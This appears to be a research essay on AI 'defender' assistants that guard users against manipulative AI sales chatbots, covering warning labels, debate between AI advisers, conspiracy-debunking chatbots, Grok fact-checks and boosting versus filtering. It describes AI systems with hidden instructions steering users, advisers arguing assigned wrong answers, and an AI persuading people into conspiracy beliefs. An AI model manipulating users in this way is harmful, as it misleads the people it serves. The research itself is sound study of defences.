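A defender could mark messages it has not checked. The "TRUE" stamps tested by Pennycook and colleagues reduced misplaced trust by removing the ambiguity about unstamped headlines, though they also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. A defender shouldn't copy the stamps directly, because a fact-checker can confirm that an event happened, but nobody can certify that a broker has no hidden motive. A mark of approval would also help any manipulative message that received one. A "not checked" label on the messaging app would avoid these problems. It should reduce misplaced trust for the same reason the stamps did, but Pennycook and colleagues did not test it.

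### Wrong verdicts that people believe

The evidence suggests that people often can't recognise the defender's mistakes, which makes those mistakes more harmful. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some of the participants whether each was accurate. Some participants saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks from people, and some saw none.

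ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. People who saw its verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and belief in the false ones it was unsure about rose by about 9. By contrast, the human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones by 18 points. They did this mainly by making people more confident in the true headlines, which a defender that only raises flags can't do.

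These results come from four headlines in one case and two in the other, and ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model that had no way to look up the news. A current model with a search engine would make far fewer mistakes. But it might be more convincing when it is wrong, because the user would have come to trust it from its other verdicts.

*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026), a study of live fact-checking cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, comes closer to conversation. The researchers had 34 people watch videos with and without a smartwatch that vibrated at false claims and briefly displayed a reason. The watch only simulated a fact-checker, since the researchers had chosen videos whose claims were already checked. The alerts improved people's judgment of the claims and led them to look more things up. But people also relied on the watch when it flagged a true claim or failed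 to flag a false one. Misplaced trust in unflagged claims can therefore arise with spoken claims as well as with headlines, though the study was small and nobody in the videos was talking to the participants.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that such systems should communicate their uncertainty, but expressing doubt in words may not be enough. DeVerna and colleagues found that when ChatGPT said it was unsure about false headlines, participants believed them more. Of the 15 headlines it was unsure about, 13 were true, so in this set "unsure" meant a headline was probably true, but participants had no way to know that.

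The warden's risk grades have a similar problem. Each of its notes began with "medium" or "high". In the simulations, it gave people's stand-ins more than twice as many high-risk notes when the adviser was manipulative, but medium-risk notes were 15 percentage points more common when the adviser was honest. A user who took "medium" to mean "probably manipulative" would have been misled. Developers could withhold the medium notes, or replace the grade with a track record, such as "about three in ten flags like this one are right". The track record would have to come from conversations like the user's, because the figure depends on how common manipulation is.

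### Too many warnings

At 100 messages a day, the defender in the example would raise about seven flags a day, five of them wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research that used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments to show that people pay less attention to security warnings as they see more of them. Changing a warning's appearance slows the decline. In another brain-imaging study they cite, people disregarded warnings much less when they came at a quieter moment than when they interrupted a task. A defender could, for instance, wait until the user has finished typing.

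Better presentation only helps with fading attention. People may also ignore flags because they have learned, correctly, that most of them are wrong, and the remedy for that is to raise fewer flags. Suppose a stricter setting catches 70% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The 1,000 messages would then produce about 24 flags instead of 67, and more than half would be right. The user would be spared 39 false alarms, but four more manipulative messages would get through. The stricter setting is better unless a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The case for it is stronger still if the user has stopped reading flags altogether, because the extra detections at the looser setting were doing no good.

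Frequent warnings can also make people vaguely suspicious of everything. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), about 90% of participants who saw warning labels on headlines remembered seeing them. When asked soon afterwards which headlines had the labels, they recalled only 60% on average. Someone who remembers a warning but not what it was about may doubt the wrong message.

Warnings that aren't about any particular message make this worse. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes an experiment in which a notice that misinformation was everywhere made accurate headlines about climate change seem less credible. It also describes one with headlines about Donald Trump, in which a general warning lowered the rated accuracy of true headlines but specific corrections of false ones did not. These results are a reason for caution about general warnings such as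 Orchinik and Rand's, which they tested only with persuasive chatbots. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which prebunking, which is also general, made people better at judging what was reliable without making them distrust everything. Teaching people to recognize manipulation therefore seems safer than warning them that it is common.

A defender can give reasons for its warnings, but the evidence that reasons strengthen a warning is mixed. *Does Explanation Matter?* (2023) tested flags on false headlines about Covid-19. People rated the headlines as slightly more accurate when the flag came with an explanation than when it appeared alone, though the difference was barely statistically significant. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that a more detailed warning helped people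 detect false news but lowered their trust in the system behind it. The researchers had made up the detail, and it may not have fitted the headlines.

Reasons also give the user a way to catch false alarms, which matters more as they become more common. This works only if the reasons are easy to check. According to research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's wrong recommendations. In five further experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem oneself. In the fund sale, the user can check a note in a few seconds if it gives the fee and links to the page where the broker lists it. To check the warden's complaint that an honest adviser had asked a "leading question", the user would have to reread the whole conversation and would still have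 no clear way to settle it.

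## Assistants that argue back: counterarguments and second opinions

A defender that only flags a message leaves the user to work out what is wrong with it. One that argues back can help by supplying a fact the persuader left out, making the best case for a different choice, or suggesting a question for the user to ask the persuader. Chandler's TruthBot, which answers every question alongside the chatbot, is one example. The drawback is that the defender has to assess funds correctly as well as detect manipulation.

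### From a sales pitch to a reply

Suppose the broker's chatbot writes, "Our growth fund has returned 8% a year over the past decade, ahead of the market's 7.5%." Both figures are accurate, but neither allows for fees. The broker's fund charges 2% a year, while a tracker fund, which simply follows the market, charges 0.2%. A defender could get from this message to a useful reply in four steps:

1. Extract the claim. The message states two returns, and a fact-checker would pass both. The claim that matters is the implied one, that the user will end up with more money in this fund.
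2. Find what is missing. The defender lists what someone would need to know to test that claim, such as fees, risk and penalties for early withdrawal. The pitch mentions none of them.
3. Check the sources. The defender looks up both fees in the funds' official documents and does the arithmetic. After fees, £10,000 would have grown to about £17,900 in the broker's fund and £20,200 in the tracker.
4. Present the reply at a useful moment. The defender shows those two amounts, with links to the documents, before the user agrees to buy.

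The second step is the hardest, because software can't find a missing fact by searching the message. A language model can probably write a decent checklist for a common purchase, but would do worse with an unusual one. If the defender can't find the fee, it can suggest that the user ask, "What would £10,000 have grown to after all charges?" If the seller evades the question, the user has a reason to wait.

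### What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied when competition between persuaders brings out more information. Imagine that a broker's fund suits 30 of its 100 clients, but nobody knows which 30. Each client will buy if the fund has at least a 50% chance of suiting them. The broker can choose any suitability test but has to report the results honestly. With an exact test, it would sell to 30 clients. It can sell to more with a vaguer test that passes all 30 suitable clients and 30 of the other 70. The fund then has a 50% chance of suiting each client who passes, so all 60 buy it, even though it is wrong for half of them.

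If a defender can run the exact test, sales fall to 30. The broker can't reverse this by running additional vague tests, because those tests don't erase what the clients have learned.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) identifies the condition under which competition between persuaders reliably helps. Whatever the others disclose, each persuader must be able to bring about any possible result that is more informative. Competition then never produces a less informative result than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. Without that condition, competition can reveal more or less than collusion, depending on the case.

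A defender meets the condition for a published fee but not for a private one, and adding a second defender that also can't see the fee would not help. The number of rivals matters in some models too. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), sellers compete for one customer by disclosing information about their own offers. Each seller discloses more as the number of sellers grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many sellers. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) supports the general pattern with a laboratory experiment in which two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

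These models assume that persuaders can't lie about the evidence and that their audience draws the right conclusion from it, but neither assumption holds in a sales chat. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, so a defender could reveal everything relevant and still lose the argument.

### Two AI systems and a human judge

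AI safety researchers have tested a similar contest, called debate, on people. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time. The single adviser is like the broker's chatbot, and debate adds a defender that argues against it.

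In an influential early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Another team found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A defender should therefore be most useful when it knows something the user doesn't, such as a fee.

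*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers on Covid-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views on Covid-19 and half sceptical, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. In some sessions a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer, and in others two advisers argued for opposite answers. The advisers all ran on GPT-4o, had relevant sources to cite, and took participants' questions over three rounds.

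With two advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With one, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The second average hides a large split, which the paper's detailed results make it possible to calculate:

| Advice | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers, arguing for opposite answers | 63% | 70% |

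An opponent makes a large difference when the first adviser is misleading. Judges who heard only the wrong side did worse than chance, while those who heard both sides did better than they had on their own. But people who heard only the right side were more accurate than those who heard both, as the first row shows. Each person judged many claims, so the figures are less precise than the total of 896 sessions suggests.

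Carro and colleagues used newer AI systems and less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, selected so that about half started with a false general belief about their subject. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

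The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The judges chose between two answers, so guessing would have given 50%, and a group that happens to start well below that will tend to improve on a second attempt. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and the reading improved their accuracy by 11 and 4 points, though neither gain was statistically significant. Debate seems to help people with questions like these, but many still end up with the wrong answer.

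A defender could also read both sides itself and tell the user who won, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on its verdict. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Undoing a false belief

The best-known evidence that an AI can help people who have already been persuaded comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

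*Science* later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The effect looks solid despite the embarrassing errors.

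The same researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, then tried to find out in *Just the Facts* (2026) which part of the conversation changes people's beliefs. In two new experiments with 2,193 people, they changed or removed one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
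| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
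| Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The comparisons in the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have small effects. Even so, the results suggest that a defender can be brief and open about its aim, and that it doesn't need to befriend the user. The conversations also worked on people with little trust in AI, though somewhat less well.

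Conspiracy theories may be an easy case, since anyone arguing against an old one can draw on decades of rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a harder test, in which the researchers tried a similar chatbot after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. They report that it could counter new theories while they were still forming. The chatbot was instructed to admit when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, and a defensive assistant would often have to do the same.

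### When one AI persuades and another replies

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested whether one AI can undo another's persuasion. One instance of a language model persuaded participants to believe a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and a second instance rebutted each of its false claims. Belief fell below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging for assistants that step in after a user has been persuaded, but the researchers' admission may explain much of the effect. A real user would have only the assistant's word that the first chatbot had misled them.

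The behaviour of the second AI matters too. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, a 2025 paper, reports on 480 people in Japan who talked with a persuading agent and a second agent, Yuu, which could object to what the persuader had just said. The main finding is that people tended to be persuaded when Yuu was. A defender that objects and then gives in could therefore do more harm than one that stays silent. A persuader could also exploit this effect by supplying its own sceptic, which would raise the user's doubts and then agree to the sale.

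In both experiments, the researchers controlled what each side did. Neither experiment shows how well a defender would answer a live sales pitch while the user was deciding what to buy.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

People on the social media platform X already ask AI for second opinions on posts. They tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply, often with the words "is this true?", and it usually answers in public within seconds. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

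The answers are of mixed quality. When both chatbots checked the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and directly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. The latest version of the study, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), reports that Grok's verdicts on 188 posts matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another, but they disagreed too often for these comparisons to establish that either Grok or the fact-checkers are accurate.

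Breaking news is harder for assistants to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was checking, and concluded that people can't rely on such systems as a foolproof check. One model labelled a fake council poster as official.

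Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts on X, made in January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the doubted posts to be true. Grok can be wrong, but another AI system that checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with about four in five. People evidently doubt many accurate claims, so a defensive assistant must be able to confirm claims as well as rebut them. X's system of user-written corrections can't do this, because it displays only notes that call a post misleading.

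Grok's answers were often hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The rest offered no evidence.

The source of a second opinion can also matter. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from AI systems improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity.

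### Where arguing back can go wrong

A counterargument is also an attempt to influence the user, so evidence that it works is also evidence of how much harm a mistaken or biased defender could do. A defender that supplies relevant facts is engaging in rational persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it, and does not need to hide its purpose. Costello and colleagues' AI did about as well when it was told only to inform. But the defender still chooses which facts to supply. The fund's fee and its past returns are both relevant, and showing only one of them would mislead the user.

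The better arguer may also win regardless of the truth. Even against a truthful opponent, the wrong answer won in about 30% of Rahman and colleagues' debates and 42% of those in Carro and colleagues' main group. Prompting the defender to give more information can make it less accurate. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bloomberg column in Bulgarian, describes a study of political persuasion with nearly 80,000 participants. When the researchers prompted chatbots to use more information, the accuracy of one GPT-4 model fell from 78% to 62%. If the persuader makes 25 claims in ten minutes, the defender would do better to find the one the decision depends on than to make 25 claims of its own.

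A defender that always argues the other side will sometimes make false claims seem credible, as broadcasters did when they gave climate scientists and deniers equal time. In the table from Rahman and colleagues' study, adding an opponent raised accuracy by 33 points when the first adviser was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the first adviser was right. As a rough estimate, constant opposition would therefore help on balance only if advisers were wrong more than about 30% of the time (14 / (14 + 33)). Brokers with hidden instructions may be wrong that often, but surely not everyone who writes to the user is.

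The remedy is for the defender to check the evidence before deciding whether to argue. If it finds that the broker's claim is true and the fund is the cheapest, it should tell the user so. The defender's advice is then only as good as its research, but a bad argument for the other side would not make up for bad research. More facts would not settle some choices, such as whether to accept more risk for a higher return. For those, the defender can explain what each option involves and let the user decide.

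Finally, users may not read any of this. Even the shortened replies in Costello and colleagues' experiment totalled nearly 600 words per conversation, and those participants were paid. Smith and colleagues' interviewees rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat, even during a study. In the middle of a sale, a user might read only one sentence from a defender, so that sentence should give the most important fact, with the rest behind a link. In the fund sale, "After fees, you would have earned about £2,300 less than in a tracker" would be enough.

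## Strengthening the user's judgment or replacing it

Suppose the note about the missing £2,300 works and the user buys the tracker fund. Six months later, another broker phones about a different product, and the defender has no access to the call. If the user asks about charges without prompting, the defender has taught them something. Otherwise, it protected them during one sale but left them as exposed as before.

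### Taking the assistant away

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes two ways of helping people decide. A nudge changes the setting of a choice so that people tend to choose in a particular direction, without forbidding any option or changing prices much. For example, an employer can enrol all staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. This works because many people do nothing, and it doesn't require them to understand pensions. A boost improves a person's competence, which they can then use as they like. It needs the person's cooperation, so its purpose has to be clear to them.

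They also offer a practical test. An intervention was probably a nudge if behaviour reverts when it ends, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour persists. Filtering goes further than a nudge, since a user can't choose to read a message that the software has hidden. But like a nudge, it changes users' behaviour rather than their abilities, so the same test applies.

For a defensive assistant, the test should also check whether people end up worse than they started, for instance because they have stopped practising. It has to use a new case, because a user who avoids the first broker may only have remembered a name. It also needs a comparison group that never had the assistant, since people may improve or lose interest over the same weeks for other reasons.

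An assistant that presents risks as counts gives its user a short-term boost, which helps only on the spot. The earlier example of 1,000 messages, in which 18 of 67 flags were correct, is easier to follow than the same facts in percentages. A long-term boost would teach the user to convert percentages into counts unaided. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a study in which a computer tutorial taught this, and people's skill had not dropped after 15 weeks. Herzog and Hertwig (2025) report in *Boosting* that the training took less than two hours.

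The table arranges six designs by how much of the judging they leave to the user.

| Design | In the fund sale | What the user might keep without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | The pitch never appears | Nothing, and no practice with sales pitches |
| Rank | The cheapest fund appears first | A habit of picking the top item |
| Give a verdict | "This adviser is steering you" | Distrust of one adviser |
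| Explain | "The 2% charge wipes out the fund's lead" | The point about charges, if it sinks in |
| Ask | "What would you have left after charges?" | A question for the next seller |
| Set practice | The user looks for the missing fact in invented pitches | The routine of looking |

The right-hand column is a set of plausible guesses, and researchers have tested only some of them.

### A month of discussing the news with a chatbot

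Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) came close to running the removal test in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone.

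- With the chatbot's help, accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than in people's first answers.
- On new items immediately after the chat, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items.
- At the start of the session, before any help, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The margin of error runs from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain, so this drop could be due to chance.

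The last figure is the best measure of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the previous chat. It shows no sign of learning, but doesn't establish that people got worse. The 15.3-point decline is harder to interpret. Rani and colleagues suggest it came from short-term dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue. A 40-minute session would have tired people in week 0 too, so fatigue explains the decline only if it got worse, perhaps because people were bored by the third session. Nobody did the same tasks without a chatbot, so the study can't separate these explanations.

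The experiment also gave people good reason to rely on the chatbot, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong. Participants changed a wrong answer in 81% of conversations. A defender that raises many false alarms might keep its users more alert, provided they could recognise the false alarms.

Participants' sense of having learned was a poor guide to whether they had. The paper classes 27% of them as "progressive learners", who started out sceptical and came to trust the AI. One complained in week 0 that the AI hadn't cited its sources, and said in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-reference. Over the same month, the group's unaided accuracy did not improve. (The categories are loose, and the paper uses the same remarks by one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.) A provider that surveyed its users about what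 they had learned could easily get results that overstated it.

There are similar worries in other fields. Rani and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study of colonoscopy, in which doctors who had used an AI detection tool became worse at finding cancer without it. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use the tool, so something else that changed during the study may explain the decline. Rani and colleagues also cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory when people find their own way. Some skills recover after people stop using a tool and others don't, and nobody knows whether the ability to resist manipulation would recover.

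### Explanations and questions

An assistant that explains its advice may not teach the user anything. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) examined how much people learn incidentally from AI advice. Every design it tested improved people's decisions while the help was available, so better decisions with an assistant don't show that the user has learned. The researchers also raise the possibility that people engage less deeply with information from an AI than with the same information from a human expert.

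The content of the explanation seems to matter. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that set the AI's reasoning beside the answer a person would probably give. In the fund sale, the assistant might write, "You may be going by the 8% return. After charges it is 6%, against 7.3% for the tracker." These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary ones did, without making their decisions less accurate. This is encouraging because the user doesn't have to struggle first, but the assistant has to guess the user's mistake correctly.

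Other designers replace the explanation with a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge the logic of socially divisive statements. An AI gave some of them explanations and gave others the relevant information as questions. People were better at spotting flawed statements with the questions than with the explanations, even though the system giving the explanations was always correct. According to Rani and colleagues, people in that study who received explanations reported going along with the AI because it sounded knowledgeable. But the experiment compared forms of help, so it doesn't show that people reasoned better after the questions stopped.

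Rani and colleagues found weak evidence on that point in their own study. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse on fake items during the chat (a correlation of −0.18, which could be chance) and better on new ones afterwards (0.29). This fits the idea that effort during the chat improves later performance. But guiding questions had a stronger correlation, 0.46, with accuracy before the chat, so the chatbot may simply have asked more of them when talking to people who were already good at the task. The study also examined up to 21 conversational habits, and about one in 20 would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance. Not every question seemed to help, since people whom the chatbot asked about their confidence did worse afterwards (−0.42).

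Questions can also change a person's opinion without teaching them a general skill. *Beyond argumentation* reports an experiment in which an AI used Socratic dialogues to prompt people to examine their views on political issues. Their positions became more moderate because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved. A month later, the effects had lasted only unevenly, and they had barely spread to issues people hadn't discussed. Similarly, a user who has learned to ask what a fund charges may not think to ask the same about an insurance policy.

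### How long a lesson lasts

Prebunking is the boost aimed most directly at manipulation. Herzog and Hertwig describe short videos that expose techniques such as scapegoating, emotionally manipulative language and false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. The videos made people better at recognising manipulation and telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy, in controlled experiments and on YouTube. The lesson would help a user whose next broker calls in six months only if it lasted that long. AI Watchdog's trial didn't test this, because its participants met the chatbot straight after their briefing.

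The 15-week result shows that a short lesson can last, but the lesson taught a single procedure for a problem that is easy to recognise, since anyone can see when a page contains percentages. When a seller leaves out a fee, there is no such cue, so a person could remember the lesson perfectly and still not notice that it applies. Rani and colleagues add that prebunking depends on anticipating particular tactics and often generalises poorly. One video about manipulation is therefore unlikely to protect people for 15 weeks.

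A defender can teach at a better time than a school can. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect people to be most motivated to learn when they feel a specific need, as someone who has just avoided a bad fund does. The lesson can also be simple. In a study they describe, owners of tiny businesses learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move money between them only with a written IOU. This kind of training improved their finances more than a standard accounting course did. For a fund buyer, "always ask for the amount after all charges" would probably work better than a lesson on how funds are structured.

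Short exercises might also help people notice when a pitch targets them personally. Herzog and Hertwig cite an experiment in which people became better at telling whether an advertisement targeted their personality type after answering eight questions about how extraverted they were. An exercise like this could help the user who responds to praise of their ambition, though noticing flattery doesn't always stop it from working.

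### The case for filtering

Learning takes time and attention, and people don't have enough of either. Someone who spent one minute assessing each of 100 daily messages would need an hour and 40 minutes a day. Email users have accepted spam filters for years, and hardly anyone complains of being out of practice at recognizing spam. Wearing a seat belt doesn't make drivers any safer when they later drive without one, and nobody considers that a flaw in seat belts. An assistant that fails the removal test may still be well worth having if it is nearly always available.

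Suppose, using Rani and colleagues' figures, that an assistant raises its user's accuracy by 21.3 points when it is present and lowers it by 15.3 points when it is absent. The user gets more answers right overall if the assistant is present for more than about 42% of decisions (15.3 / (15.3 + 21.3)). With the smaller loss of 6.8 points, the threshold is 24%. Even on a pessimistic reading of the study, then, a dependable assistant that covered most of a person's decisions would do more good than harm. This rough calculation assumes that the assistant is as accurate as the researchers' chatbot and that all mistakes are equally serious.

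Some users, such as an exhausted parent or the man with early dementia, can't manage more thinking. Herzog and Hertwig accept that boosting demands ability and motivation, and that it could increase inequality. They also warn against making individuals responsible for problems that others create. If a broker hides a fee, the broker is to blame for the customer's loss, even if the customer didn't complete a training exercise.

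Herzog and Hertwig's own list of useful skills includes "critical ignoring", choosing what to disregard to save attention for better information. A person who deletes every unsolicited investment offer unread is well protected even if they can't name any manipulative tactics. A filter does the same thing automatically, and users who chose the rule themselves seem to have lost nothing.

### The case for boosting

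The calculation above also assumes that the assistant is absent at random, but a persuader can choose a time when it is absent. If the broker can't get past the defender in the chat, it can suggest a phone call or a coffee. The decisions a user makes alone may then be the most dangerous ones, and a small loss of skill could outweigh many small gains in protected conversations. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a browser extension meant to support critical thinking about online text, quotes a description of users as the "last line of defense" against misinformation, which is literally true when a persuader can move the conversation away from the assistant.

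A skill also leaves the provider with less power than a filter does. The company can change a filter overnight, raise its price or sell it to a new owner, but it can't take back a user's habit of asking about charges. But a company that sells subscriptions has little incentive to teach such skills, because it gains little from users who no longer need its product. Forethought wants AI to inform people's decisions, and warns that outsourcing decisions entirely could, if taken too far, gradually disempower humanity.

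A filter's mistakes are often invisible, since the user never sees what it removed. With boosting, the user can at least compare a wrong or outdated lesson with what happens next. A user who asks about charges and gets a full and honest answer has learned something about the broker.

### Whether delegating can be autonomous

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning knowledge gained from what others tell us, have mostly resisted the conclusion that boosting respects epistemic autonomy and filtering doesn't. David Hume thought we should trust other people's word as far as experience has shown it to be reliable. Thomas Reid thought we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason for doubt. On either view, a person can reasonably accept a claim they haven't checked. John Hardwig went further in the 1980s, arguing that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to think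 for oneself. For example, someone who asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together will usually do better than someone who tries to work it out alone.

These arguments support some delegation to a defender, but each has a condition. Hume's requires the defender to have a track record in the same kind of case. Few people buy enough funds to observe one themselves, so the user would need published tests or other people's experience. Reid's allows trust only until there is a reason for doubt, such as the provider earning commission from one of the funds. Hardwig's applies where the expert knows more than the user, which is true of the fund's fee but not of how much risk the user is willing to accept.

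A person who chooses whom to rely on, and for what, stays autonomous only if they can also take a decision back later. They won't take it back from a bad adviser unless they notice that the advice is bad. The user doesn't need to be able to judge every fund, but does need enough skill to see when the defender's reasons don't hold up, or to know where to get a second opinion. Filtering that weakened this skill would undermine the autonomy that justified the delegation.

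Rani and colleagues' transcripts offer weak evidence of how an assistant could come to replace its user's judgment. Users' agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, while signs of independent thinking stayed between 6% and 8%. However, these figures come from software that matched phrases such as "you're right" and "I think", a crude method, and most of the agreement was warranted. A more informative experiment would have the assistant give a few wrong verdicts after a month of good ones. If users objected to the wrong verdicts and accepted the rest, they would still be supervising the assistant.

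### Mixed designs

Users can write the filter themselves. Herzog and Hertwig describe an app called one sec, whose users list the websites and apps they want to use less. Whenever they try to open one, the software makes them wait a few seconds and decide whether to go on. After six weeks, people were opening those apps 57% less and were more satisfied with their time on social media. A defender could let users set a similar rule for payments, such as holding any payment over £500 to a new recipient until the next morning. Herzog and Hertwig count such "self-nudging" as a boost because the user understands and controls the pause. But the 57% reduction was measured in people who still had the app. To show that the app passes the removal test, its designers would need evidence that users who lost it kept pausing or set up a pause by some other means.

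The defender could also divide the work by what is at stake, silently removing mass-produced scams and saving its explanations and questions for large or unusual decisions, when people have more reason to think. But users who never see a crude scam in writing might forget what one looks like and fall for one over the phone. A trial could test this by making mock scam calls to participants after several months, with their advance consent. If they had become easier to fool, the defender could show users a few blocked messages each month as practice.

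The assistant could also help less as the user improves. In the first fund sale, it would explain the missing fee. In the next, it would ask what the user still needs to know, and later it would stay silent until the user had provisionally decided. Forethought's sketch of a Socratic coach has some of this restraint, since it does most of its thinking off-screen and lets the user do most of the talking. The designers would need to show that, weeks later, users acting alone handled new kinds of pitch better than people who never had the assistant.

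They would also have to count the bad purchases users made while the defender withheld its help. In AI Watchdog's trial, making people write a reply didn't significantly reduce compliance, which is a reason for caution. A defender could limit the damage by letting users practise on invented pitches and small purchases. If users were about to put their savings into the wrong fund, it would tell them about the fee immediately.

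## What the defender must know about its user, and the cost to privacy

A defender can object to a high fee without knowing anything about its user, because a high fee is bad for every buyer. But some messages are manipulative only because of who receives them. To catch those, the defender needs a user model, a stored or inferred picture of the user's traits, beliefs, habits and weak points that would also be useful to a manipulator.

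### A message that looks harmless

Suppose a broker's chatbot writes, "Have you thought about who would pay if you needed care one day? With this plan, it would never fall to your children." Financial advisers ought to raise the cost of care, so a defender that sees only the chat would let the message pass. But this user's father spent his last years in a care home that the family could barely afford. She has told her sister that she lies awake worrying about putting the same burden on her own children, but she hasn't told the broker.

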